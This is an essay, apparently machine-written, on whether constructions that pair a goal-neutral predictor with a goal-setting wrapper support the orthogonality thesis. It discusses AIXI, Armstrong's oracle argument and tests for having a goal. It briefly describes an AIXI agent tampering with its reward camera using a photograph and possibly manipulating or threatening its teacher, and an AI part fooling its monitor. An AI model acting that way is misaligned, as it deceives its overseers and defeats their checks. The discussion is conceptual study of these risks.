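# What predictor-plus-wrapper constructions show about the orthogonality thesis

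## The thesis, the predictor and the wrapper

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in 2012. If the thesis is true, we cannot infer that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise or good enough to do no harm. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.

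Some arguments for the orthogonality thesis work by construction. They start with a system that only predicts, then add parts that use its predictions to pursue a goal the builder chooses. People disagree about what this proves. It may show something about minds in general, or about machines that people assemble from parts, or only that a builder can keep a goal in a separate component. The answer depends partly on which version of the thesis is meant, since the versions differ considerably.

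### Bostrom's statement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph along which possible agents can vary freely. Each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. His example goals are deliberately unlike human ones: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as the agent's future allows.

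Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. (Müller and Cannon contrast this with a broader, general intelligence.) An agent can be intelligent in this sense whether or not its ends are sensible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is completely indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that the man could still plan flawlessly around it. He treats moral knowledge in the same way. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might reason superbly about means and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. David Hume's view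 that beliefs alone cannot motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may have too little memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also allows that an agent may "have" a goal only if the goal is "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", and this integration could require processing power and perhaps intelligence. He mentions this in passing, but it bears directly on any design that keeps the goal in a separate component.

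Bostrom's most important caveat is in a footnote. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even if people knew how to build "the intelligence part".

### Four claims under one name

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and an agent with that wish could hardly have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy. An agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the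 goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. This thesis concerns which agents are possible. Armstrong does not try to show that a given agent could grow more intelligent while its goal stayed fixed, or change its goal while its intelligence stayed fixed.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky splits the thesis differently in *Orthogonality Thesis*. His weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent optimises for paperclips. This is an existence claim, so a single design that cannot take on some goal does not refute it. Yudkowsky's example of such a design is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be refitted to care about diamonds in the outside world. Bostrom's thesis, Armstrong's restricted thesis and Yudkowsky's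 weak form are close enough to share the label "weak orthogonality", the claim that for almost any goal, some highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible.

Strong orthogonality adds that the agent need be no more complicated, and no less capable, than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would not forget to eat, or to do useful science, along the way. The claim is that an agent which wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally able agent that does it for the money. Some goals are hard for everyone, paid or not, and that difficulty does not count against the claim. For example, nobody could make a certain cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as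 zero as often as possible, or make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky says explicitly that a special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips would count against the claim, which leaves it open to refutation.

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, gives the strong form a more exact reading. If *C* stands for the amount of code that something requires, then

$$C(\text{agent}) \approx C(\text{intelligence}) + C(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}.$$

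On this reading, the intelligence and the goal share nothing and do not interfere with each other, so having both takes the sum of the resources each takes alone. Taylor rejects this view and its opposite, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents do not split cleanly into a part that improves with intelligence and a part that intelligence leaves unchanged.

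Neither weak nor strong orthogonality settles what people could actually build. Armstrong treats that question separately and defends a more cautious conclusion, the buildability claim: if humans could build superintelligent AI at all, there would be "extremely little constraint" on the final goals it could have. He contrasts this with two rival claims. Incompleteness is the claim that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the claim that every human-designed superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human motivations. Incompleteness alone would defeat the buildability claim, though Armstrong notes that people who argue about the thesis often have convergence in mind.

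The most ambitious version, the independence claim, is statistical. It holds that, in the systems people will actually get, knowing how intelligent a system is gives almost no information about its goals. Because only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, some readers conclude that a superintelligent system would almost certainly be hostile or indifferent to humanity. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes this from bare possibility and from the moderate view that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and criticizes people who argue about AI risk for shifting between the three. The name encourages this confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom's phrase "in principle" does too. Taylor also finds it ambiguous, since a combination of intelligence and goal may exist in the mathematical sense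 and still be far less natural or likely than others. Bostrom himself remarks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is consistent with weak orthogonality, but, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, it amounts to asserting a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals.

The same essay reports two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option saying that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The polls suggest that some people hold each reading, but they cannot show how common either is, because the samples are tiny and a reader's comment may have influenced the second poll.

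### One paperclip maker, four opinions

Weak orthogonality can be true even if strong orthogonality is false. Someone might accept weak orthogonality because they think at least one possible program plans superbly and has no final goal except making paperclips. The same person might reject strong orthogonality because they think such a machine has to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this blind spot makes it a poorer planner than a machine that makes paperclips for pay.

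A second person sees no need for a blind spot and accepts the strong form as well, but rejects the buildability claim because they think every training method within human reach would produce something other than a paperclip maker. These views are consistent because an elegant program can exist without anyone having a way to find it.

A third thinks that any competent laboratory could build the machine, but still denies that intelligence and goals are independent. Almost all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life. If friendly goals prove about as easy to instil as others, most highly intelligent systems will have them, so intelligence and goals will be correlated in practice even though logic doesn't require it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists this as one of several ways a strong correlation could arise.

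Some writers accept only part of the thesis. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a genius paperclip maker is possible, but denies that one would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. It argues that a system that kept "paperclip" as its target while its understanding of physics changed would have to keep translating between the new physics and a rough human category, and that systems without that burden would tend to win. The winners it predicts would value intelligence itself and might be indifferent to people, so the essay is not an argument that AI will be friendly. Its central sentence, "intelligence is not a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload", is almost a direct denial of the predictor-plus-wrapper construction.

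### From prediction to action

A predictor is a system that outputs estimates of what would happen, including what would happen if someone took a given action. An oracle is a highly capable predictor that answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition restricts the system's actions but not its goals, so an oracle in this sense could have goals of its own and pursue them through its answers.

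The wrapper is everything that a builder adds to a predictor to make it act. It has three parts:

- an objective, which gives each predicted outcome a score;
- a way of searching through the available options;
- a link to action, which carries out the option that the search selects.

Predictor and wrapper running together make up a composite system. In the usual notation of decision theory, the composite system takes the action

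$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\, U(o).$$

Here *A* is the set of available actions, *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) is the predictor's estimate of the probability of outcome *o* if the system took action *a*, and *U* is the objective. The sum is an action's expected score, the arg max is the search for the action with the highest expected score, and the link to action then performs *a*\*. Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip maker has the same parts. Its two factual questions are how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that would produce many. A predictor can answer the first question, and the wrapper's search deals with the second.

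In an invented example, a factory can follow plan A or plan B. The predictor estimates that plan A would produce 900 boxes of paperclips and 100 of staples, and that plan B would produce 200 of paperclips and 700 of staples. The composite system follows plan A if its objective counts paperclips and plan B if it counts staples, though the predictor's four estimates are the same in both cases.

That sameness is one of two conditions for a predictor to be goal-neutral. Its answers must not depend on the objective they will serve or on the effects of giving them. The predictor would break the first condition if its estimate for plan A fell from 900 to 800 because the person asking wanted staples. It would break the second if it lowered the estimate to steer the factory away from plan A.

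The research organisation LawZero recently made a proposal of this kind. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. They call it disinterested because its answers are supposed to depend only on its starting assumptions, its class of models and its data, and not on any preference about what the answers will cause. To secure this, they require "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a candidate predictor for the downstream effects of its outputs.

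A disinterested predictor can still forecast consequences, including how a scheming agent will behave and what will happen once its own forecast becomes public. Bengio and colleagues base their design on the difference between predicting an agent and being one. Any agency a task requires comes from separate code around the predictor, which they call scaffolding and which serves as the wrapper. Their safety argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor. They acknowledge that someone could still use the predictor as part of an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems out of scope.

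Defenders of the thesis argue that if a very capable goal-neutral predictor can exist, builders can combine it with different objectives to make systems that predict consequences equally well but pursue different goals. Anyone who denies that high intelligence can go with almost any goal must then deny that such a predictor is possible or that a wrapper can use it. Armstrong makes this argument using oracles.

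Each step of that reasoning raises a question of its own, and the questions call for different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Idealised constructions | If computation costs nothing, can a composite system exist for almost any goal? |
| Conceptual analysis | When the objective sits in the wrapper, does the goal belong to the predictor, to the composite system or to neither? |
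| Theory of bounded agents | With limited computation, memory and data, what does it cost to keep prediction independent of the goal it serves? |
| Theory of predictors | Does training a system to predict well give it goals of its own? |
| Experiments | When researchers change the objective and keep the learned model, how much of the skill carries over, and how far do language models follow goals that conflict with their training? |
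| Deployed systems | Do the agents now in use resemble a predictor in a wrapper, and which version of the thesis does the argument for catastrophic risk need? |

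## Idealised constructions: proofs that such a system can exist

Ignoring limits on computation, one design that accepts almost any goal would be enough to establish weak orthogonality. The usual candidate takes the action with the highest expected score according to its predictor. Suppose a company owns a piece of land and has three options. Its predictor supplies the following figures, which the company can treat as certain.

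| Action | Paperclips | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Build a factory | 900 | 10 |
| Plant a forest | 5 | 800 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |

An objective that awards a point per paperclip selects the factory. One that awards a point per tree selects the forest, and one that deducts a point per paperclip selects doing nothing, since 0 is higher than −5 and −900. If an objective awards one point per paperclip and *w* points per tree, the factory scores 900 + 10*w* and the forest 5 + 800*w*, so it selects the forest when *w* is more than about 1.13. The figures in the table are the same for every objective.

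The table only works for objectives it has columns for. Someone who wants to create local jobs can't use it until the predictor adds a column for jobs. If the figures were averages over uncertain outcomes, someone who wanted at least 500 trees, with no credit for fewer, would need the probability of reaching 500. The predictor has to provide the information needed to score each option by the objective. This requirement causes trouble for AIXI, the best-known ideal agent.

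### AIXI as the limiting case

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combines decision theory with a universal method of predicting sequences. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act if it knows the probabilities, and the prediction method supplies probabilities when the agent doesn't know them.

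AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. It lives for *m* cycles. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes the whole agent in one line (with *T* here for the machine that runs the programs):

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

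The formula is easiest to read from the right. *T* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the environment that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program whose output matches a particular history, so programs that predict wrongly drop out. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which gives a 10-bit program eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. If only those two matched AIXI's experience so far, AIXI would give them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9.

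The sum of future rewards in the square brackets is the objective. The alternating maximums and sums are the search. At each future cycle, AIXI averages over what it might perceive and picks the action with the best average, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. It then performs *a*ₖ, and the cycle repeats. AIXI is thus a predictor in a wrapper, and both can use unlimited computation.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Small approximations exist, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple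 form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The same machinery for learning and planning therefore served several objectives. These environments are tiny, so the result provides little evidence about a highly intelligent system.

Genewein and colleagues also note that, in principle, the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. This suggests training an increasingly universal predictor and then building explicit planning and decision-making around it. However, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a universal agent that predicts its own returns, meaning the total reward it will collect, rather than the environment's next output. The objective is then part of what the agent predicts, so changing the reward changes the predictions too. A goal-neutral predictor is therefore one way to build an ideal agent, but the mathematics of universal agents does not require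 it.

### Which goals fit into AIXI

Armstrong uses AIXI as his first piece of evidence for the restricted thesis. A builder can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards AIXI when the world matches the goal, and AIXI will maximise whatever reward signal it receives.

But AIXI's final goal is then the reward rather than paperclips. Suppose a camera counts paperclips, AIXI gets one unit of reward for each, and the table has a fourth option, which is to hold a photograph of a full warehouse in front of the camera. This option yields no paperclips but a camera count of 50,000, so AIXI would choose it. AIXI makes paperclips only as long as that is the best way to get reward, much like the people in Yudkowsky's story whom aliens pay for paperclips. Hutter himself asks whether an AIXI robot living among people would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

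A builder can't easily fix this by making AIXI's objective the number of real paperclips. AIXI's hypotheses are programs of every kind, and they share only the fact that they output observations and rewards. One might simulate atoms, another track objects, and a third contain nothing that anyone could identify as a paperclip, so no single rule for counting paperclips would work across all of them. This is why Yudkowsky treats the related design AIXI-tl as an exception that cannot take on some goals.

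Other ideal agents have a different weakness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses Daniel Dewey's proposal for an "observation-utility maximizer", which uses its own utility function to score predicted futures instead of trying to predict an external reward signal. Such an agent has no reason to choose the photograph if its utility function counts paperclips and its predictor represents them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess agent that assigns 1 to winning board states and −1 to losing ones. The main drawback the paper identifies is that someone has to write the utility function by hand. This is a serious problem for building a machine with good values, but it matters much less for an existence proof, because a utility function can exist without anyone knowing how to write it.

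Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to more goals. Their version does not need rewards and accepts any continuous function that assigns a non-negative utility to histories of actions and percepts. Continuous means, roughly, that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function, where a policy is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens.

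Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and receives 1 − 1/*t* for taking it at step *t*. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 100 earns 0.99. The agent always does better by waiting one more step, but earns nothing if it waits forever. The extension also keeps one of AIXI's limits, since the agent scores its own actions and perceptions and can't directly score what it doesn't perceive.

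Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than one. The same work shows that a builder must decide whether the missing probability means that the agent might die or only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, a choice the simple table omits. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and each later step's weight is half the one before. If ending means death, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3. Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst rewards the environment could offer. The worst here is 1 per step, which raises the value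 of action 2 to 4/3 and reverses the decision. The predictor and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the wrapper needs a rule for missing probability as well as an objective.

### Goals without a limit

Valuing paperclips without limit causes a different failure. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment, with a computable lower limit on each of those probabilities. Its utility is a computable function of everything it perceives. If this utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. If it lacks only an upper bound, expected utility is either undefined or infinite. In both cases the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

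The proof shows that there is a sequence of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Suppose, for example, that environment *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and would show the agent 4ⁿ paperclips. It then contributes 2ⁿ to the expected number of paperclips, and the sum of these contributions, 2 + 4 + 8 + …, grows without limit. The same problem arises for every action that leaves such environments possible, so the arg max has no finite expected utilities to compare.

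De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown that, with probabilities of this kind, a computable utility function has a convergent expected utility if and only if it is bounded. The extension by Wyeth and Hutter excludes unbounded utility functions from the start, because a continuous function on their space of histories has to be bounded.

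A bounded goal can still be very ambitious. A score of *N*/(*N* + 1000) for *N* paperclips rises with every extra paperclip and never reaches 1. When outcomes are certain, it ranks them as a plain count does, but it treats gambles differently. A guaranteed 1,000 paperclips scores 0.5, while a coin toss between 10,000 and none scores about 0.45, even though the coin toss yields 5,000 on average. The theorem therefore barely weakens the claim that superintelligent agents could be obsessed with paperclips, but it does mean that "more or less any final goal" excludes some goals that people describe in a single phrase, such as maximising the expected number of paperclips without limit.

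### How intelligent is AIXI?

The constructions also assume that AIXI is highly intelligent. Whether it is depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and these depend on the machine *T*, because a program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. For pure prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

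Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Nothing that happens while the agent follows the policy counts against this hypothesis, so the agent never learns that it could deviate without losing all future reward. It abandons the policy only if it expects the policy to bring almost no reward. In one of their examples, AIXI is rewarded for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, yet it sticks to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

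AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never takes, and a wrapper needs both kinds of prediction. In the table, the forest row can stay wrong forever if the agent never plants a tree. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence. An AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on a formal measure of intelligence that uses a different prior, and for some choices of the measure's prior, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

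The result also shows that the same universal predictor can work better with some objectives than others, even with unlimited computation. The dogmatic prior keeps a reward-seeking agent on its policy. But an agent with the same prior that wanted as little reward as possible would deviate at once, because it would expect zero reward forever after deviating. This is consistent with weak orthogonality, because a builder may choose a different prior to suit each goal.

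Exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes plant a forest and discover that nothing terrible happens. But Leike and Hutter warn that strong guarantees require a great deal of exploration, including actions the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In some environments, the agent could fall into a trap it can never leave.

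### From ideal agents to possible ones

Besides AIXI, Armstrong describes a second ideal agent. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that computes the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside the universe, which has a measurable goal. The supercomputer is still impossible to build, but it avoids the problem with the photograph because a predictor that models physical objects can predict how many paperclips exist as well as how many the camera records.

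To get from here to an agent that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving a goal G to a super-agent like AIXI and asking it to design a physically possible AI that would accomplish G. The AI it designs could exist even though the super-agent can't. Any design the super-agent could find is a possible design, whether or not anyone finds it.

That last step is sound, but it doesn't show how good the design would be. The super-agent would find the best feasible agent for G, which might be mediocre. Someone who thinks that certain goals cripple a mind with limited resources will say that, for those goals, even the best feasible agent would be mediocre.

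Armstrong replies that this person has to believe there is a goal G for which no efficient real-world algorithm exists. It would follow that a highly motivated human society with huge resources would fail to design one in a million years, and that no form of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Because a society also counts as an algorithm, even a human society determined to achieve G itself would have to fail. He thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

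Armstrong acknowledges that the later claims follow from the first and mainly show how strong it is, so they should not count as separate evidence. The claim about human societies does draw on experience, because people have organised themselves competently around many strange projects. But they often do so for pay or under threat, and in Armstrong's example of a society designing an algorithm, the motivation can be a threat. A society that makes paperclips to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal. Its success would show that planning for paperclips is no harder than other planning, but not whether an equally competent agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

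The claim that some goal has no efficient agent is modest, and Armstrong's restricted thesis already concedes a few such goals. To threaten a thesis about "more or less any" goal, the denier has to claim that a large class of goals have no efficient agent, which is much harder to believe.

### The oracle argument

Armstrong's most direct use of a predictor is the oracle argument. It has three premises:

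1. An oracle could exist that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions.
2. A human-level AI with goal G could exist.
3. This AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, and take the option that best accomplishes G.

If all three are true, a composite system that pursues G with superhuman intelligence could exist. Armstrong runs the argument in reverse, as a modus tollens, so that anyone who thinks no superintelligent system could have goal G must reject at least one premise. He considers the second and third safe, and concludes that his opponent must say oracles are impossible. He finds this hard to accept, because every superintelligence must predict the consequences of its own actions. His opponent would have to say that only systems with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

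A denier has more ways out than that:

- **Reject the oracle.** *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to doing so. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, it argues, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs in order to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect evolved minds to combine the two. To rule out the oracle, it would also have to cover predictors that people train or program.
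- **Reject the human-level AI.** Armstrong argues that human motives already cover an enormous range and that builders could extend it. One of his devices is a subroutine that acts like someone holding a gun. It measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if progress is poor. The threatened part pursues G only in order to survive, so the device works only if the whole program counts as having G.
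- **Reject the connection.** A human-level AI may never think of the best plan, may misunderstand the oracle's answers, or may have too many options to check. It could ask the oracle to name the best plan for G, but then the oracle is doing the search as well as the forecasting.
- **Say that the goal would not last.** The AI might learn something from the oracle that makes it give up G. People who believe in convergence would expect this if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them.
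- **Accept the system but deny that it is one mind with goal G.** This is a conceptual objection, and no proof about the system's behaviour can answer it.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The oracle argument starts with a human-level AI that already has goal G, so it shows only that the goal can be pursued with greater intelligence. This is not a problem against an opponent who accepts that a human-level AI could have paperclips as its final goal but thinks that greater intelligence would change that goal. Against someone who doubts that any agent could have such a final goal, the argument assumes part of what it should prove. The argument with an adviser outside the universe has the same limitation, because the adviser's partner inside the universe already has a goal.

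The construction assumes less if a bare wrapper replaces the human-level AI. The wrapper is a short program that picks whichever option on a list would yield the most paperclips according to the oracle. No part of this system had a final goal beforehand. However, more now depends on the oracle, which has to predict how many paperclips each option would yield, and on whoever writes the list. Armstrong makes a similar point about AIs that have an explicit utility function in their code. The thesis would be trivially true for them, because a programmer could substitute another function. He does not rely on such designs for his argument, since neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no separate function to replace.

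A related claim about language models, the prediction orthogonality thesis, holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a language model can continue a story about a brilliant villain or an incompetent one without having to share either character's aims.

The original statement of this thesis derives it from the orthogonality thesis and the assumption that agents are predictable in principle, so using it to prove orthogonality would be circular. The thesis would depend on orthogonality even if it were presented differently. If no brilliant paperclip maker were possible, an accurate predictor would have none to simulate, and its stories about one would contain plans that fail. If the plans did work, the simulation would already be a system that plans brilliantly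 to make paperclips. Evidence that models can produce competent plans for many different characters would support both theses, but it would have to come from experiments.

### What follows from an existence proof

The claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must come to value human welfare is false if even one precisely defined agent plans superbly for something else, even if nobody could ever build it. Yudkowsky makes this argument using formulas for agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI is a counterexample if its prior is reasonable, because it maximises its reward regardless of the effect on people.

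AIXI is a weaker counterexample to claims about machines that people could make. It shows that capability alone does not guarantee any particular final goal, which is roughly how *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis. But nobody trains AIXI, so it leaves the buildability and independence claims open.

Strong orthogonality is harder to establish. Replacing the objective in an AIXI-like formula changes only one term, so the definition grows by roughly the length of the new objective. This fits Taylor's additive formula well. But the definition leaves out time and memory, the resources that a goal and the intelligence serving it might have to compete for.

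The ideal agents also cannot reflect on themselves. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension that addresses this by letting agents reason about environments that contain other universal agents. Yudkowsky concedes that the simplest formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves. Taken alone, these formulas leave open the possibility that an agent able to examine and rewrite itself would always end up with one particular goal. He points to work on reflective agents whose preferences remain stable and whose designers can still choose any utility function.

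As of early 2017, those agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If the time were exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a proposition of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and one of size 10 would take a number of steps with 309 digits. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must expect researchers to be able to make such designs efficient for some goals, such as protecting all sapient life, but not for others, such as making paperclips. He says there is no known reason to expect this difference. The challenge is fair, but the lack of a known reason is modest evidence when nobody has yet made the designs efficient for any goal. To answer it, a denier would have to name a resource, such as memory or training data, whose scarcity makes some goals harder to pursue than others.

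## Conceptual analysis: whose goal is it?

Someone can accept every proof about AIXI and oracles and still reject the orthogonality thesis. They could argue that although a composite system might turn a whole planet into paperclips, no single part of it is highly intelligent and also has the goal of making paperclips. On this view, the predictor is intelligent but lacks that goal, and the wrapper that scores paperclips may be only a few lines of code with very little intelligence.

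This is the relocation objection. It charges the builder with moving the goal into an outside part, and it runs as follows:

1. The composite system's intelligence is all in the predictor.
2. The goal is in the wrapper, and the predictor does not share it.
3. A system supports the orthogonality thesis only if the part that is intelligent is also the part that has the goal.
4. Therefore the composite system does not support the orthogonality thesis.

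Premise 2 is true by design if the predictor is goal-neutral. Premise 1 is roughly right if "intelligence" means knowing what would happen, but Bostrom's sense of the word includes planning, and a system that only answers questions makes no plans. With ten options each day for thirty days, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, so something has to search through them cleverly.

The argument depends on premise 3. Even if all the intelligence were in the predictor, the conclusion would follow only if the orthogonality thesis required a single part of the system to have both the intelligence and the goal. Armstrong doesn't require this. He counts an agent as intelligent if it can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner process looks like. People also have parts, and we say that a woman wants lunch even though her visual cortex doesn't.

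The objector can reasonably reply that hunger changes what the woman notices, and that what she learns about meat may change what she wants to eat. In the composite system, by contrast, forecasts flow from the predictor to the wrapper and nothing flows back to alter the objective. Premise 3 is more plausible if it requires that a system's intelligence be able to affect its goal, and that the goal survive that influence.

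Whether the thesis needs even that much depends on how one reads it. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a common assumption that goals and core intelligence can be "cleanly factored apart". A commenter answers that the familiar thesis is, in effect, weak orthogonality, which doesn't require an AI's parts to fit together in any particular way, so a composite system qualifies. If the thesis is about factoring, a composite system is weak evidence about brains or trained networks, because its goal and intelligence can be separated only where its builder joined them.

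### Four tests for having a goal

The relocation objection also assumes that we can tell which thing has the goal. Philosophers and AI researchers use several tests for this, and these give different results in some simple cases.

| Case and goal | Similar outcomes from different starts | Best explanation of behaviour | Integrated into reasoning | Kept over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine with its scores reversed: losing | Yes, on the board | Yes, on the board | In choosing moves only | Until someone reverses the scores again |
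| Employee: the employer's goal | While the pay lasts | No, wages explain more | Only if the employee comes to care | No |
| Gun wielder or corporation inside an AI: goal G | While the monitoring works | Yes, unless the rest of the AI fools the monitor | In the monitor only | While the monitor stays in control |
| Oracle alone: paperclips | No | No | No | No |
| Oracle with a wrapper: paperclips | Yes, as far as its forecasts reach | Yes | In choosing, but not in forecasting | Yes, if it can protect its settings |

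Armstrong's informal test, given in a footnote, is that an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

A chess engine searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions, giving high scores to those in which it is likely to win. If a programmer multiplies every score by −1, the same search looks for ways to lose. It will find them from many different openings, so the engine passes the test for losing.

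However, the reversal alone does not properly change the goal. A mid-game score estimates who will win if both sides play to win. After the reversal, the search chooses moves as if both sides were trying to lose, but the scores are still estimates for ordinary chess. Only the score for checkmate depends solely on the goal. The others are partly predictions, so they would have to be learned again for the new goal.

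The test also depends on how much the starting positions may vary. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, treats an engine's ability to win however its opponent moves as a limited kind of wanting. In this behaviourist sense, a system wants something if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles. A commenter objects that the engine does nothing if someone flips over the board. Its goal is therefore limited to the game. Similarly, a bookkeeper produces tidy accounts even when the receipts arrive late or in disorder, but not after three months without pay.

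**Best explanation.** The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to a related view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Having beliefs and intentions would explain how a model can use a new name to refer to a new thing. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, so meeting its standard doesn't prove that a system is conscious or intelligent.

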